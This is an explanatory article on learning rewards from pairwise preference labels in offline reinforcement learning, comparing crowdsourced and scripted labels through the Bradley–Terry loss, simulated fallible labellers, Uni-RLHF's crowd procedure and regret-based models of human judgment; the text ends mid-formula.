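# Crowdsourced versus scripted preference labels for reward learning in offline reinforcement learning

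## How a reward is learned from comparisons in a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent receives the state of its environment, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the last few frames of a video game, and picks an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then returns a number, the reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

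For many tasks, the hard part is writing the function that produces those numbers. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of stable walking, where an engineer has to weigh speed, energy use and an upright torso and combine them into a single number. The alternative is to show a person two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can work for Atari games and simulated robots, with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback per task.

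If a hand-written reward exists, a program can label the same comparisons by adding up the reward over each clip and choosing the clip with the larger total. These labels are cheap and consistent, but they contain no information beyond the hand-written reward. People may notice things in a clip that the reward leaves out, but they also make mistakes, so experiments on each task are needed to determine which labels produce the better agent.

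### From recordings to a policy

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) defines the offline setting as a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and next states, with no rewards and no chance to act in the environment. The goal is a policy that earns a high return under a reward function that the algorithm can learn about only through comparisons. The recordings need not show the task. In one of the paper's experiments, they showed a simulated point robot moving only between random places in a maze. A person preferred clips that looked like part of a counter-clockwise lap, and the resulting policy circled the maze, although no recording contained a full lap.

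*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of human and scripted labels in this setting, and it combines a labelling platform with crowd labels for about thirty tasks. A sampler draws pairs of segments from the dataset, most simply at random, where a segment is a run of consecutive recorded steps. For the locomotion tasks, each segment has 200 steps and plays as a four-second clip, and each dataset gets 2,000 pairs. A paid worker with no background in reinforcement learning watches both clips and marks one as better or the two as equal. The platform stores the answer as (1, 0), (0, 1) or, for a tie, (0.5, 0.5). Each locomotion label therefore covers 400 recorded steps but does not identify which of them determined the worker's answer.

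The next stage fits the reward model, which in its simplest form is a small neural network that takes the state and action at one step and outputs one number. Yuan and colleagues train three such networks together and limit the output to between −1 and 1. For game images they use a convolutional network, and for some tasks a transformer, which scores each step using the steps before it as context. The fitted model assigns a reward to every step in the dataset, including steps in segments that no worker watched. An offline algorithm then learns a policy from the dataset with these rewards. Any offline algorithm can be used, because this stage never uses the labels themselves.

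### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Fitting a reward to comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. Nearly all of this work uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the learned reward at step $t$, and $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments. The probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ is

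$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

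$$L = -\left( y_0 \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \right)$$

Here $(y_0, y_1)$ is the stored label.

Suppose the learned rewards add up to 3.0 over one segment and 2.0 over the other. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, so the model's probability that the labeller prefers the first segment is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. If the labeller chose that segment, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chose the other one, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the sums are equal, so training on a tie label pulls the two sums together.

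When the predicted reward sums of two segments differ by 5.0, the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to the higher one being preferred, and a mistaken label for the other adds about 5.0 to the loss. A few careless labels on easy pairs can therefore add more to the loss than many honest disagreements on close pairs. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the loss from that mistaken label to about 2.9. *Uni-RLHF* makes no such allowance in its loss and relies on filtering out bad labels beforehand.

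Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. If the segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised their learned rewards to a mean of zero. The constant is harmless in tasks of fixed length. But if an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive reward at every step favours staying up and a negative one favours falling early, regardless of what the labellers thought of the clips.

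### Learning without trying anything out

Most offline learners estimate a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The standard update moves Q(s, a) towards

$$r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s′ is the next state. The trouble lies in the maximum. It runs over all actions, including those absent from the recordings, where the estimate of Q rests on no data. Some of these estimates are too high by accident, and the maximum picks out exactly those. An agent with access to the environment would try the action and find out. Offline the error stays, and the update carries it back to earlier states.

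The three learners in *Uni-RLHF* handle this differently. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. It fits a second function, V(s), to the Q-values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. At a typical setting, errors get a weight of 0.7 where Q is above V and 0.3 where it is below, so V settles near the value of the better recorded actions, and V(s′) replaces the maximum in the update. The policy then copies recorded actions, with a weight that grows exponentially in Q − V. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), adds a penalty to the usual training loss that lowers Q for actions the current policy favours and raises it for recorded ones. Under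 the paper's assumptions, the policy's estimated value then comes out too low rather than too high. (According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the lowering term alone reduces the estimate too much, and the raising term tightens it.) TD3BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021), adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy update of TD3, an existing online algorithm, so that the policy is trained to choose actions with high Q but is penalised for departing from the recorded action.

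These methods are several years old, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still draws the same lesson from IQL, that a policy can improve on its data without maximizing over actions the data do not support.

### Dataset names and normalized scores

The locomotion, maze and robot-hand tasks come from *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark of recorded behaviour by Fu and colleagues. The locomotion datasets cover three simulated robots, the two-legged walker2d, the one-legged hopper and the flat, cat-like halfcheetah. Each dataset's name gives the robot, followed by the source of the recordings. "Medium" data is a million steps recorded from a policy whose online training was stopped early. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts that policy at about a third of expert performance. "Medium-replay" holds everything the agent did during training until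 it reached the medium level, including its clumsy early attempts. "Medium-expert" is half medium and half expert behaviour. Tables shorten these names to m, m-r and m-e.

In the maze tasks, "medium" instead refers to the size of the maze. In the Atari data, it refers to recordings from between the nine-millionth and ten-millionth steps of training. Yuan and colleagues chose the medium Atari recordings over the expert ones because, with expert data, good imitation is enough without a learned reward.

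After training, the researchers run the policy in the simulator and measure its return. D4RL results then appear as a normalized score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

If a random policy earned 100 and an expert 4,100, a policy that earned 3,100 would score 75. Scores can exceed 100, as when IQL reaches 111.72 on walker2d-medium-expert after training on the task reward. All datasets for one robot share the same reference returns, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so a score of 40 means the same performance on hopper-medium as on hopper-medium-replay. The Atari results are game scores instead, and the driving results are success rates.

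That formula always uses the return under the benchmark's own reward, whichever reward the policy learned from. A policy that gave up some speed for a gait people liked better would therefore score lower. Yuan and colleagues list this as an open problem with their benchmark, and in the D4RL comparison it favours labels computed from the task reward.

### Three sources of reward

Christiano and colleagues ran each task in three ways, with human labels, with labels from a program, and with the real reward. *Uni-RLHF* applies the same design to fixed datasets. In its tables, "Oracle" means the offline learner trains directly on the task reward, without labels or a reward model. "ST" (scripted teacher) means a program labels the pairs by summed task reward and a reward model learns from those labels. "CS" (crowdsourced) means paid non-experts supply the labels, and the rest of the pipeline is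 the same as for ST.

Oracle uses the task reward directly, while ST uses a reward learned from comparisons that a script labels with the task reward, so a gap between them measures the effect of learning from comparisons. ST can do better than Oracle, although one would expect it to do worse because the network has to estimate the reward at every step from a few thousand choices. In the 2017 robot experiments, agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited the steps that usually lead to success. So if agents trained with crowd labels beat Oracle, human judgment is not necessarily the reason.

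Comparing ST with CS tests the effect of human judgment. If the pairs, the reward model and the learner are the same, only the labels differ, so any gap has to come from what people saw or got wrong, or from chance, with three training runs per result. Comparing CS with Oracle addresses a more practical question, whether paying for labels can replace designing a reward, but it can't separate the effect of using human labels from the effect of learning the reward.

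### Offline and online preference learning

Most of the early work on preferences was online. The 2017 system ran three processes in parallel: the agent acted and learned from the current reward model, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and a third process refitted the reward model to the growing set of answers. The clips therefore changed as the agent learned. *Uni-RLHF* also has an online mode and used it to teach a simulated walker repeated front flips, a behaviour for which a suitable reward is hard to write. The system sampled 20 new pairs for labelling every 10,000 steps and refitted the reward model after every 50 new labels, and 200 comparisons were enough to teach the flips.

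Christiano and colleagues also tested reward learning with labels collected only at the start of training. The agent still acted freely, but the reward model no longer received comparisons of its newer behaviour. Performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the task, and that part was misleading in the situations the agent reached later. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with learning rather than "provided statically".

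Offline preference learning uses comparisons between clips from a fixed set of recordings. This can work because the learner keeps the policy close to those recordings, so the policy is less likely to reach situations where the reward model is unreliable. Nobody has to run an unfinished policy on a road or a robot to collect a comparison, which is an advantage where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. However, no new clips can be collected to reveal mistakes in the learned reward. A cautious learner may also stay near good recordings whatever the reward is. For example, Shin and colleagues found that on many standard datasets, a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as the true one.

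## How scripted labels and crowd labels are made

A program makes scripted labels by comparing the summed task rewards of two segments, so it needs only the recorded rewards, not video. Suppose a walking robot earned an average of 3.1 per step in one 200-step segment and 2.9 in another. The totals are 620 and 580, so the program picks the first segment. The label does not record the size of the gap, so it would be the same if the robot had fallen over at once in the second segment.

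The simplest labeling program adds up the reward in each of two segments and picks the second unless the first has a larger total, so it picks the second whenever the totals are equal. In the ant maze tasks of D4RL, where a four-legged robot must find its way to a target, the reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Two segments that both miss the target therefore total zero, and the program picks the second even though the rewards give no reason to prefer it. Exact ties are rare when the reward changes at every step.

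### Simulating a fallible labeller

Early work on preferences, including the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, used this error-free program when simulating people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for online preference learning, that this made the tests too easy, because people make mistakes. Collecting real answers for every algorithm under test would have been too slow, so they built a scripted teacher with five adjustable parameters, which applies the same steps in the same order to each pair.

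It first compares the larger of the two totals with a threshold, δ_skip. If even the better segment falls below it, the program discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. It then checks whether the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, and if so it returns a tie, (0.5, 0.5). For the remaining pairs it draws the answer at random with probability

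$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}$$

where H is the number of steps in a segment and r is the task reward. Finally, it flips the answer with probability ε.

The parameter β sets how closely the choice follows the reward. At β = 0 the program picks either segment with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the one with the larger sum. The parameter γ, which differs from the discount factor in reinforcement learning, makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. The last step of the segment has weight 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, the value Lee and colleagues used, the step ten places before the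 last has weight 0.35, and the last 22 steps hold about 90% of the total weight. In a four-second locomotion clip from *Uni-RLHF*, those 22 steps would last less than half a second.

Both β and ε produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the program picks the worse segment 38% of the time when the sums differ by 0.5 and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. With ε = 0.1, it gets one pair in ten wrong, however obvious the answer is. Errors from ε are worse for the Bradley–Terry loss, which is highest when an easy pair is labeled wrong. When β = 1 and γ = 1, the program's formula is the same as the one the reward model assumes, except that it uses the task reward instead of the learned reward.

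Lee and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and ran two online algorithms on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks, ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels, including when ties and skipped pairs were allowed. They often did poorly with ε = 0.1, and also with β = 1, even though β = 1 produces exactly the pattern of errors that the reward model is designed for. On the harder locomotion task, which used a four-legged robot, allowing ties or skipping pairs gave better results than forcing a choice every time. This is some reason to let human workers answer "equal" too, although the experiment was online and had no human workers.

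Later papers have kept this scheme. For example, *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, defines its error-free, tie-giving, skipping, short-sighted and mistaken teachers in the same way.

The simulated teachers' parameters can model human errors, such as forgetting the start of a clip or pressing the wrong button, but not preferences missing from the task reward, such as a dislike of limping. Simulated teachers are therefore useful mainly for testing whether an algorithm still works with bad labels.

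For its ST results, *Uni-RLHF* uses labels without simulated errors and treats them as equivalent to expert labels. In *B-Pref*, "Oracle" means the teacher that gives these error-free labels, not training directly on the task reward.

### Instructions for the crowd

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, with varied professions and academic backgrounds. They wanted to imitate the cheap, non-expert labelling that a company might buy. The paper doesn't report the pay rate, the labelling time or the number of workers per task, though it does state that each worker received a task with its instructions. If each worker labelled only one task, three or four people would have labelled each dataset, and one person's habits could considerably affect its labels.

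The general question was which of the two clips is more helpful for achieving the agent's goal. Workers did not have to work out for themselves what "helpful" meant, because each task came with written criteria. For the two-legged walker, the stated goal is to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. The criteria continue roughly as follows:

- If one robot is about to fall or walks abnormally, for example by slipping or using only one leg, it loses to a robot that walks normally, even if it has travelled further.
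- If both walk steadily, the one that covers more distance wins.
- If both are in trouble, the better clip is the one in which the robot keeps a normal posture for longer or gets further.
- If none of this settles the matter, the worker may answer "equal".

The hopper and halfcheetah criteria follow the same pattern. For opening a door with a robot hand, the criteria favour the clip with the larger opening angle, and speed breaks ties. In three of the five Atari games, workers are told to choose the clip with more scoring, a criterion very close to the task reward. Yuan and colleagues also asked the Atari workers to play the game for at least ten minutes before labelling. The driving criteria rank arrival and collisions ahead of speed.

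Workers then saw five example pairs for their task, which the researchers had labelled and analysed in detail. During labelling, the researchers mixed in a small set of pairs they had labelled themselves and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on those pairs. They also checked answers as they came in and rewrote the task description to address common problems. They write that the procedure "aligns the intent of crowdsourcing with experts".

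### Clip lengths and dataset sizes

| Tasks | Datasets with crowd comparisons | Steps per clip | Frames per second | Length on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 9 | 200 | 50 | 4.0 s |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 200 | 50 | 4.0 s |
| Robot hand | 6 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 s |
| Driving | 3 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 s |
| Atari | 5 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 s |

Each of these 29 datasets has 2,000 labelled pairs, for 58,000 in total. In a thirtieth dataset, with 4,000 pairs, workers rate a walker on separate attributes such as speed and stride. That dataset is not used to compare CS with ST.

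Workers saw the driving clips at 1.5 times normal speed. Each simulator step lasts a tenth of a second, so 50 steps cover five seconds of traffic and play in about 3.3 seconds. It is hard to know whether the faster playback affected the labels. It might make a near miss look worse or make it easier to overlook.

Yuan and colleagues list crowd labels for six robot-hand datasets, the "human" and "cloned" recordings of three tasks. They also report CS scores for three datasets of expert recordings, which appear in neither the instructions nor the list of label sets. The reward models for these may have come from labels on the other recordings of the same task, but Yuan and colleagues do not explain this.

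### How closely the crowd followed the experts

Yuan and colleagues tested their procedure on one task, a left turn across an intersection in simulated traffic. They sampled 300 segments and labelled them themselves to provide expert labels for comparison. Five crowd workers then each labelled 100 segments under three conditions: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Accuracy rose significantly with each addition, and with the filter the crowd labels agreed with the expert labels 98% of the time.

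Agreement of 98% is very high for human comparisons. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. However, there are two reasons not to apply the 98% figure to the other tasks. First, the left-turn criteria mostly concern facts that anyone can check, such as whether a car reached the finish line or hit something. Judging whether a robot "walks abnormally" is more subjective, and Yuan and colleagues report no such test for the walker. Second, the filter removes work that disagrees with the experts, and the test then measures agreement with the experts, so the filter raises the figure almost by construction.

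The result is still impressive as a measure of how well non-experts can follow instructions. But the authors wrote the criteria, chose and explained the examples, and threw out answers that differed too much from their own, so the CS labels largely reproduce the authors' written criteria. A worker who sincerely preferred a slower, more relaxed walk would have looked inaccurate, so the filter might have removed their labels.

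So if CS and ST lead to different policies, part of the difference may come from researchers' two specifications, one in plain language and one in code. The comparison is still useful because plain language can include things like "about to fall" that are awkward to program, and a person can recognise them in a video without anybody defining a threshold. This is arguably the main advantage of crowd labels. But the experiment gives little evidence about what non-experts would prefer without researchers' instructions.

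### Expert human labels

Before *Uni-RLHF*, offline experiments with real people used much smaller sets. Kim and colleagues labelled all the pairs for *Preference Transformer* themselves. They argued that control tasks need better feedback than language tasks, that platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk can return noisy answers, and that training workers takes substantial effort. Worked examples and filtering raised accuracy in the left-turn test, which supports their concern about noisy answers from untrained workers but also suggests that the training can be fairly short.

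Their locomotion sets have 500 pairs for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert one. The ant mazes have 100 pairs for the medium-sized mazes and 1,000 for the large ones. *Uni-RLHF* has four to twenty times as many labels for the locomotion datasets. If policies trained on one paper's expert labels do better or worse than policies trained on the other's crowd labels, the number of pairs could explain the difference as easily as the labellers' skill.

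Kim and colleagues also report labelling times, but the figures are hard to believe as printed. They give at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the medium-expert locomotion sets and the large mazes. That would mean at most 1.2 seconds per pair for the 500 medium-replay pairs, but 36 to 72 seconds per pair for the 100 medium-expert ones. Swapping the two locomotion entries would give about 6 to 14 seconds per pair, which is closer to the 4 to 7 seconds for the large mazes. But the swap is a guess, and it would not explain how 500 pairs in a robot-arm dataset were labelled in ten minutes, so I would not base a budget on these numbers.

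In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained policies from expert labels without first fitting a reward. They reused Kim and colleagues' labels for the hopper, the walker and a pen-turning task, and collected new ones by the same protocol for the remaining tasks. Each set has 100 to 500 pairs. Under that protocol, researchers first define the desirable behaviour, such as keeping the hopper balanced, and the labeller judges accordingly, so expert human labels also follow a written definition of the task. Because both papers use the same hopper and walker labels, agreement between their results on those robots does not count as a second sample of human judgment.

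### Combining several people's answers

A researcher who can pay for more answers can either have new pairs labeled or ask several people about the same pair. Yuan and colleagues describe no rule for combining votes. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If five workers each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs. This takes five answers per pair, enough to label five times as many pairs once each.

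A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Chhan and colleagues instead use the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from 2014 for estimating how reliable each worker is when nobody knows the correct answers. Write $f_i(x_k)$ for worker i's answer on pair k, with +1 for the first segment and −1 for the second. The combined label is

$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat v_i\, f_i(x_k)\right)$$

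where M is the number of workers and $\hat v_i$ is the weight of worker i. The weights come from a table of how strongly each worker's answers vary together with every other worker's, the covariance matrix. If workers err independently, two of them agree more often than chance only insofar as both track the right answer. Accurate workers therefore have high covariances with one another, and the leading eigenvector of the matrix gives them large weights. Someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero. With weights of 0.6 for two workers and 0.2 for three others, the two win a disagreement by 1.2 to 0.6, although a majority vote would go against them.

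To test this, Chhan and colleagues simulated workers with the *B-Pref* formula, mixing values of β, γ and ε so that most workers had error rates between 15% and 40%. They drew 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 workers) and compared the combined labels with those of the error-free script. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, but the difference was usually no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the workers differed more in reliability.

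They then trained agents online with two crowds of 15 workers. For one crowd, the weighted vote had cut the error rate by about 4 points, and agents trained on its labels earned higher returns than those trained on majority labels in all three locomotion tasks. For the other, the two methods had similar error rates and the agents performed about equally well. A few points of label accuracy can therefore affect returns, although a formula generated both the workers and their errors.

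The method would also have multiplied the labeling work for *Uni-RLHF*, because every worker in a crowd has to label every pair. Even with seven workers per pair, 58,000 comparisons would have required 406,000 answers. The method also assumes that workers' errors are independent, which they may not be if the workers have read the same instructions and watched the same clips from the same camera angle. If a stumble is hard to see from the side, most workers will miss it, and no weighting of their votes will correct the label.

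Workers may also disagree because they value different things, rather than because some make errors. In another simulation, Chhan and colleagues had 11 workers reward a hopping robot for moving forward and 4 reward it for jumping high. On clips from an agent early in training, the weights separated the two groups. On clips from a later agent, which moved forward and jumped high at the same time, the groups gave the same answers and the weights no longer separated them. A fixed dataset can hide a difference of opinion in the same way if people comparing its recordings never have to choose between the things they value.

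## Why people and scripts disagree about the same pair of clips

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why crowd labels might be better than scripted ones. They write that scripts are "prone to shortsighted behaviors" and that people may notice details of an Atari game that a simple reward leaves out. They present the second reason as a hypothesis, and they did not test either one separately. They also found that the learned reward correlated strongly with the hand-written one on four locomotion tasks, which suggests that the labels added limited nuance.

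"Nuance" in human judgment could mean at least four things. A person may consider where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it, give some moments more weight than others, care about a quality that the reward omits, or rank one criterion above another where the script adds them up. A programmer could imitate some of these with a few lines of code. In those cases, the advantage of human labels would come from the richer criterion, and a program applying it would do about as well as a person.

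### A hopper that falls at the end

At each step, the one-legged hopper's task reward is its forward speed plus a bonus for staying up, minus a penalty for effort. Suppose the bonus is 1, the penalty is 0, and each clip lasts 200 steps. In clip A, the hopper averages a speed of 2.5 but topples at the very end. In clip B, it averages 2.0 and stays steady. The total reward is 200 × (2.5 + 1) = 700 for A and 200 × (2.0 + 1) = 600 for B, so an error-free script picks A.

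The written criteria in *Uni-RLHF* put a normal gait ahead of distance, so B is the better clip by those criteria. Kim and colleagues gave a similar instruction for the hopper, to mark down an unsteady landing even if the robot covered more distance.

All four explanations predict that a person will choose B. The run in A is about to end, the fall is the most striking moment in either clip, the steady gait looks better, and the labeller may put staying upright first. We can't tell from a single label which was the reason, but other pairs could separate them. If the hopper stumbles halfway through and recovers completely, the stumble is still striking but hardly affects what happens after the clip ends. If it hops with an odd twist that neither slows it down nor threatens its balance, the only reason to mark it down is a preference about gait.

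### Disagreement in real labels

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of an error-free script. They describe the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks" and warn that testing with scripted labels alone can be misleading. But some of their label sets have only 100 pairs, and sampling error in those sets could shift the measured disagreement rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between tasks could be due to chance.

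In one pair of clips from the ant mazes, the person took the ant's direction of travel into account and gave the correct label, while the script did not. In another, the script picked the ant that was closer to the target, but the person rejected it because it had flipped over. In a third pair, which shows the two-legged walker, the script did not account for a fall.

The instructions explain some of the disagreement. Labellers had to rate an ant lower if it had fallen or was moving away from the target, even if it was closer to the target than the other ant. A person who followed this rule was bound to disagree with any script that measured only distance.

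The script's choice in the flipped-ant pair is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues write that it picked the ant closer to the target, but the ant maze reward gives equal totals to two ants that both miss the target. Either the script used some measure of distance, or it picked that ant by default. If it picked by default, the disagreement would not reflect a difference in judgment. The script in the paper always picks one clip, whereas the people could answer that the clips were equally good, so ties in total reward could raise the disagreement rate in every task with such a sparse reward.

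A better script could handle both ant examples. It could check direction by measuring the ant's distance to the target along the corridors at the start and end of each clip, and detect a flip by reading the torso's orientation from the simulator.

### Judging a clip by its regret

A sum of rewards can miss the difference between good and bad behaviour even when the reward itself is right. A game of chess, for example, usually has no reward until it ends, so any two clips from the middle have equal sums no matter how well the players moved. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible course of action. For tasks in which every action has a certain outcome, they define the regret of a segment σ as

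$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the return that an optimal policy would get from state $s$ onward, and $s_0$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the first and last states of the segment. Regret is the return the agent could have gotten from the start, minus the sum of what it did get during the segment and what it can still get afterward. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the summed reward with negative regret to predict choices.

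Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a target five steps away, so $V^*(s_0) = -5$. If it takes two steps towards the target, it loses 2 points and has three steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the opposite direction, it also loses 2 points but has seven steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards in both segments sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first segment.

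In the hopper example, clip A is 100 points ahead. If both clips start from equally good positions and the robot can earn nothing after a fall, clip B has the lower regret as long as its robot can still earn more than 100 points. At its current 3 points per step, that takes 34 more steps, or about 0.7 seconds. The script gets this pair wrong largely because the clips end too soon. The regret model and the summed-reward model make identical predictions when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

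Regret could also explain a preference for the ant that travels in the right direction, but only if later rewards count for less. Without discounting, a target that the ant can eventually reach is worth 1 from anywhere in the maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth 0.37 from 100 steps away and 0.13 from 200 steps away, so moving away from it adds regret.

### The delivery-game experiments

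To see how people judge paths, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, gained a point for a coin and lost a point for a roadblock. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, and participants drove the van on practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

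Participants' answers departed from the summed rewards even though they had learned the full reward, so a missing reward term is unlikely to explain the difference. Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs large enough to test.

Regret also predicted people's answers better overall, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip. Ignoring ties, this means the regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. The regret model still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Part of the reason may be that Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, while their model assumes that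 people can recognise optimal play.

They also used the answers to learn reward functions. With about 18 to 90 answers per training set, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always produced one, although the regret model's policies usually had slightly higher returns. The comparison was fairly favorable to the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policies did worse than random ones.

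*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) used the delivery game again to test whether people's way of judging can be changed. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. Showing each path's summed reward or regret next to it shifted people's answers towards that quantity, and so did training people to calculate it. In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game judged paths in a different game. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret made no significant difference. In the new game, people with no such training followed regret more closely than people trained in summed reward followed summed reward. This supports the original finding that people lean towards regret by default, although each group had only ten participants.

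The wording of the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. Yuan and colleagues asked their workers which clip was more helpful for achieving the agent's goal. That wording seems likely to make people look ahead, but neither delivery-game study tested it, and both used short paths on a grid, which differ greatly from four-second videos of a walking robot.

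If outcomes depend on chance, a poor decision can turn out well, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore separate two ways of looking ahead. Regret, in its general form, depends only on the decisions, while the change in expected return also includes luck. They added tunnels with random exits to the delivery game and tried a question aimed at each measure, but neither question shifted answers significantly towards its intended measure. They also describe a related model by Marklund and Van Roy (2024), which does not assume that people know how the environment works or that they judge the future by an optimal policy.

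### Scripts that look ahead

A script can also look ahead. Knox and colleagues wrote a program that labels segments by regret and tested it on 100 randomly generated delivery games. At every dataset size, using regret for both the labels and the learning produced near-optimal policies more often than using summed reward. The program could calculate the optimal value function, $V^*$, almost exactly because the grids are small. For a hopper, a programmer would have to estimate $V^*$, perhaps from a policy trained on the task reward, and errors in the estimate would cause errors in the labels.

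A script that compares sums of reward without error can also discard information the learner needs. In an example from the same paper, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9. But in both cases the script ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. Because the labels are identical, the learner cannot tell from any number of them which action to take. Labels based on regret would differ between the two cases, because they compare the decisions rather than the outcomes.

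Labels based on regret also change the meaning of the learned reward. The regret of a segment is the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over its steps, where $Q^*$ is the return from taking the recorded action and acting optimally afterwards. A standard reward model fits a sum of per-step numbers to people's choices. If those choices follow regret, the model estimates $Q^* - V^*$, up to a constant, instead of the task reward. This quantity is zero for the best action and negative for every other action, so an agent could act well by picking the action with the highest value at each step, without planning ahead. Crowd labels might therefore help an offline learner even if the workers' goals exactly match the task reward. The constant is still a problem in tasks where episodes can end early.

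### Moments that stand out

Kim and colleagues emphasise a different habit, which is that people are sensitive to remarkable moments. They cite work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and an eye-tracking study of Atari players, who took longer to react and moved their eyes more in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. Their preference model therefore replaces the plain sum of learned rewards with a weighted one:

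$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

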